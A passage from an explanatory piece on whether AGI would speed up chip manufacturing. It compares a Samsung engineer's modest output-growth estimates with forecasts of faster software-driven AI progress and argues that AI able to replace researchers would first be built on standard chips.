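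A Samsung engineer who deploys AI in an American fab is more sceptical that AI will greatly speed up production. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* supposes that AI can do all office work at ten times human speed and that humanoid robots become available immediately. The engineer still expects chip output to grow only 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7, and output of advanced chips to grow 16.8 to 18.2 percent instead of 14. This estimate covers only the next two to three years, which is too short to build many new fabs, so it is compatible with Forethought's view that the production loop starts last and slowly.

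Software progress would probably speed up before hardware does. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thinks the software feedback loop will most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and could compress ten. At three times the present speed, AI would make about a year's progress in the 17 weeks that a single experimental wafer spends in the fab.

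AI that could replace the world's chip researchers would therefore have to be developed on standard chips, since nothing else will be available in time. In that respect, the third position depends on the second. New devices could then give such AI much more computing power, but they would arrive too late to affect when it first appears. AI that only assists engineers can already port programs and speed up design, but that helps new architectures more than new devices.
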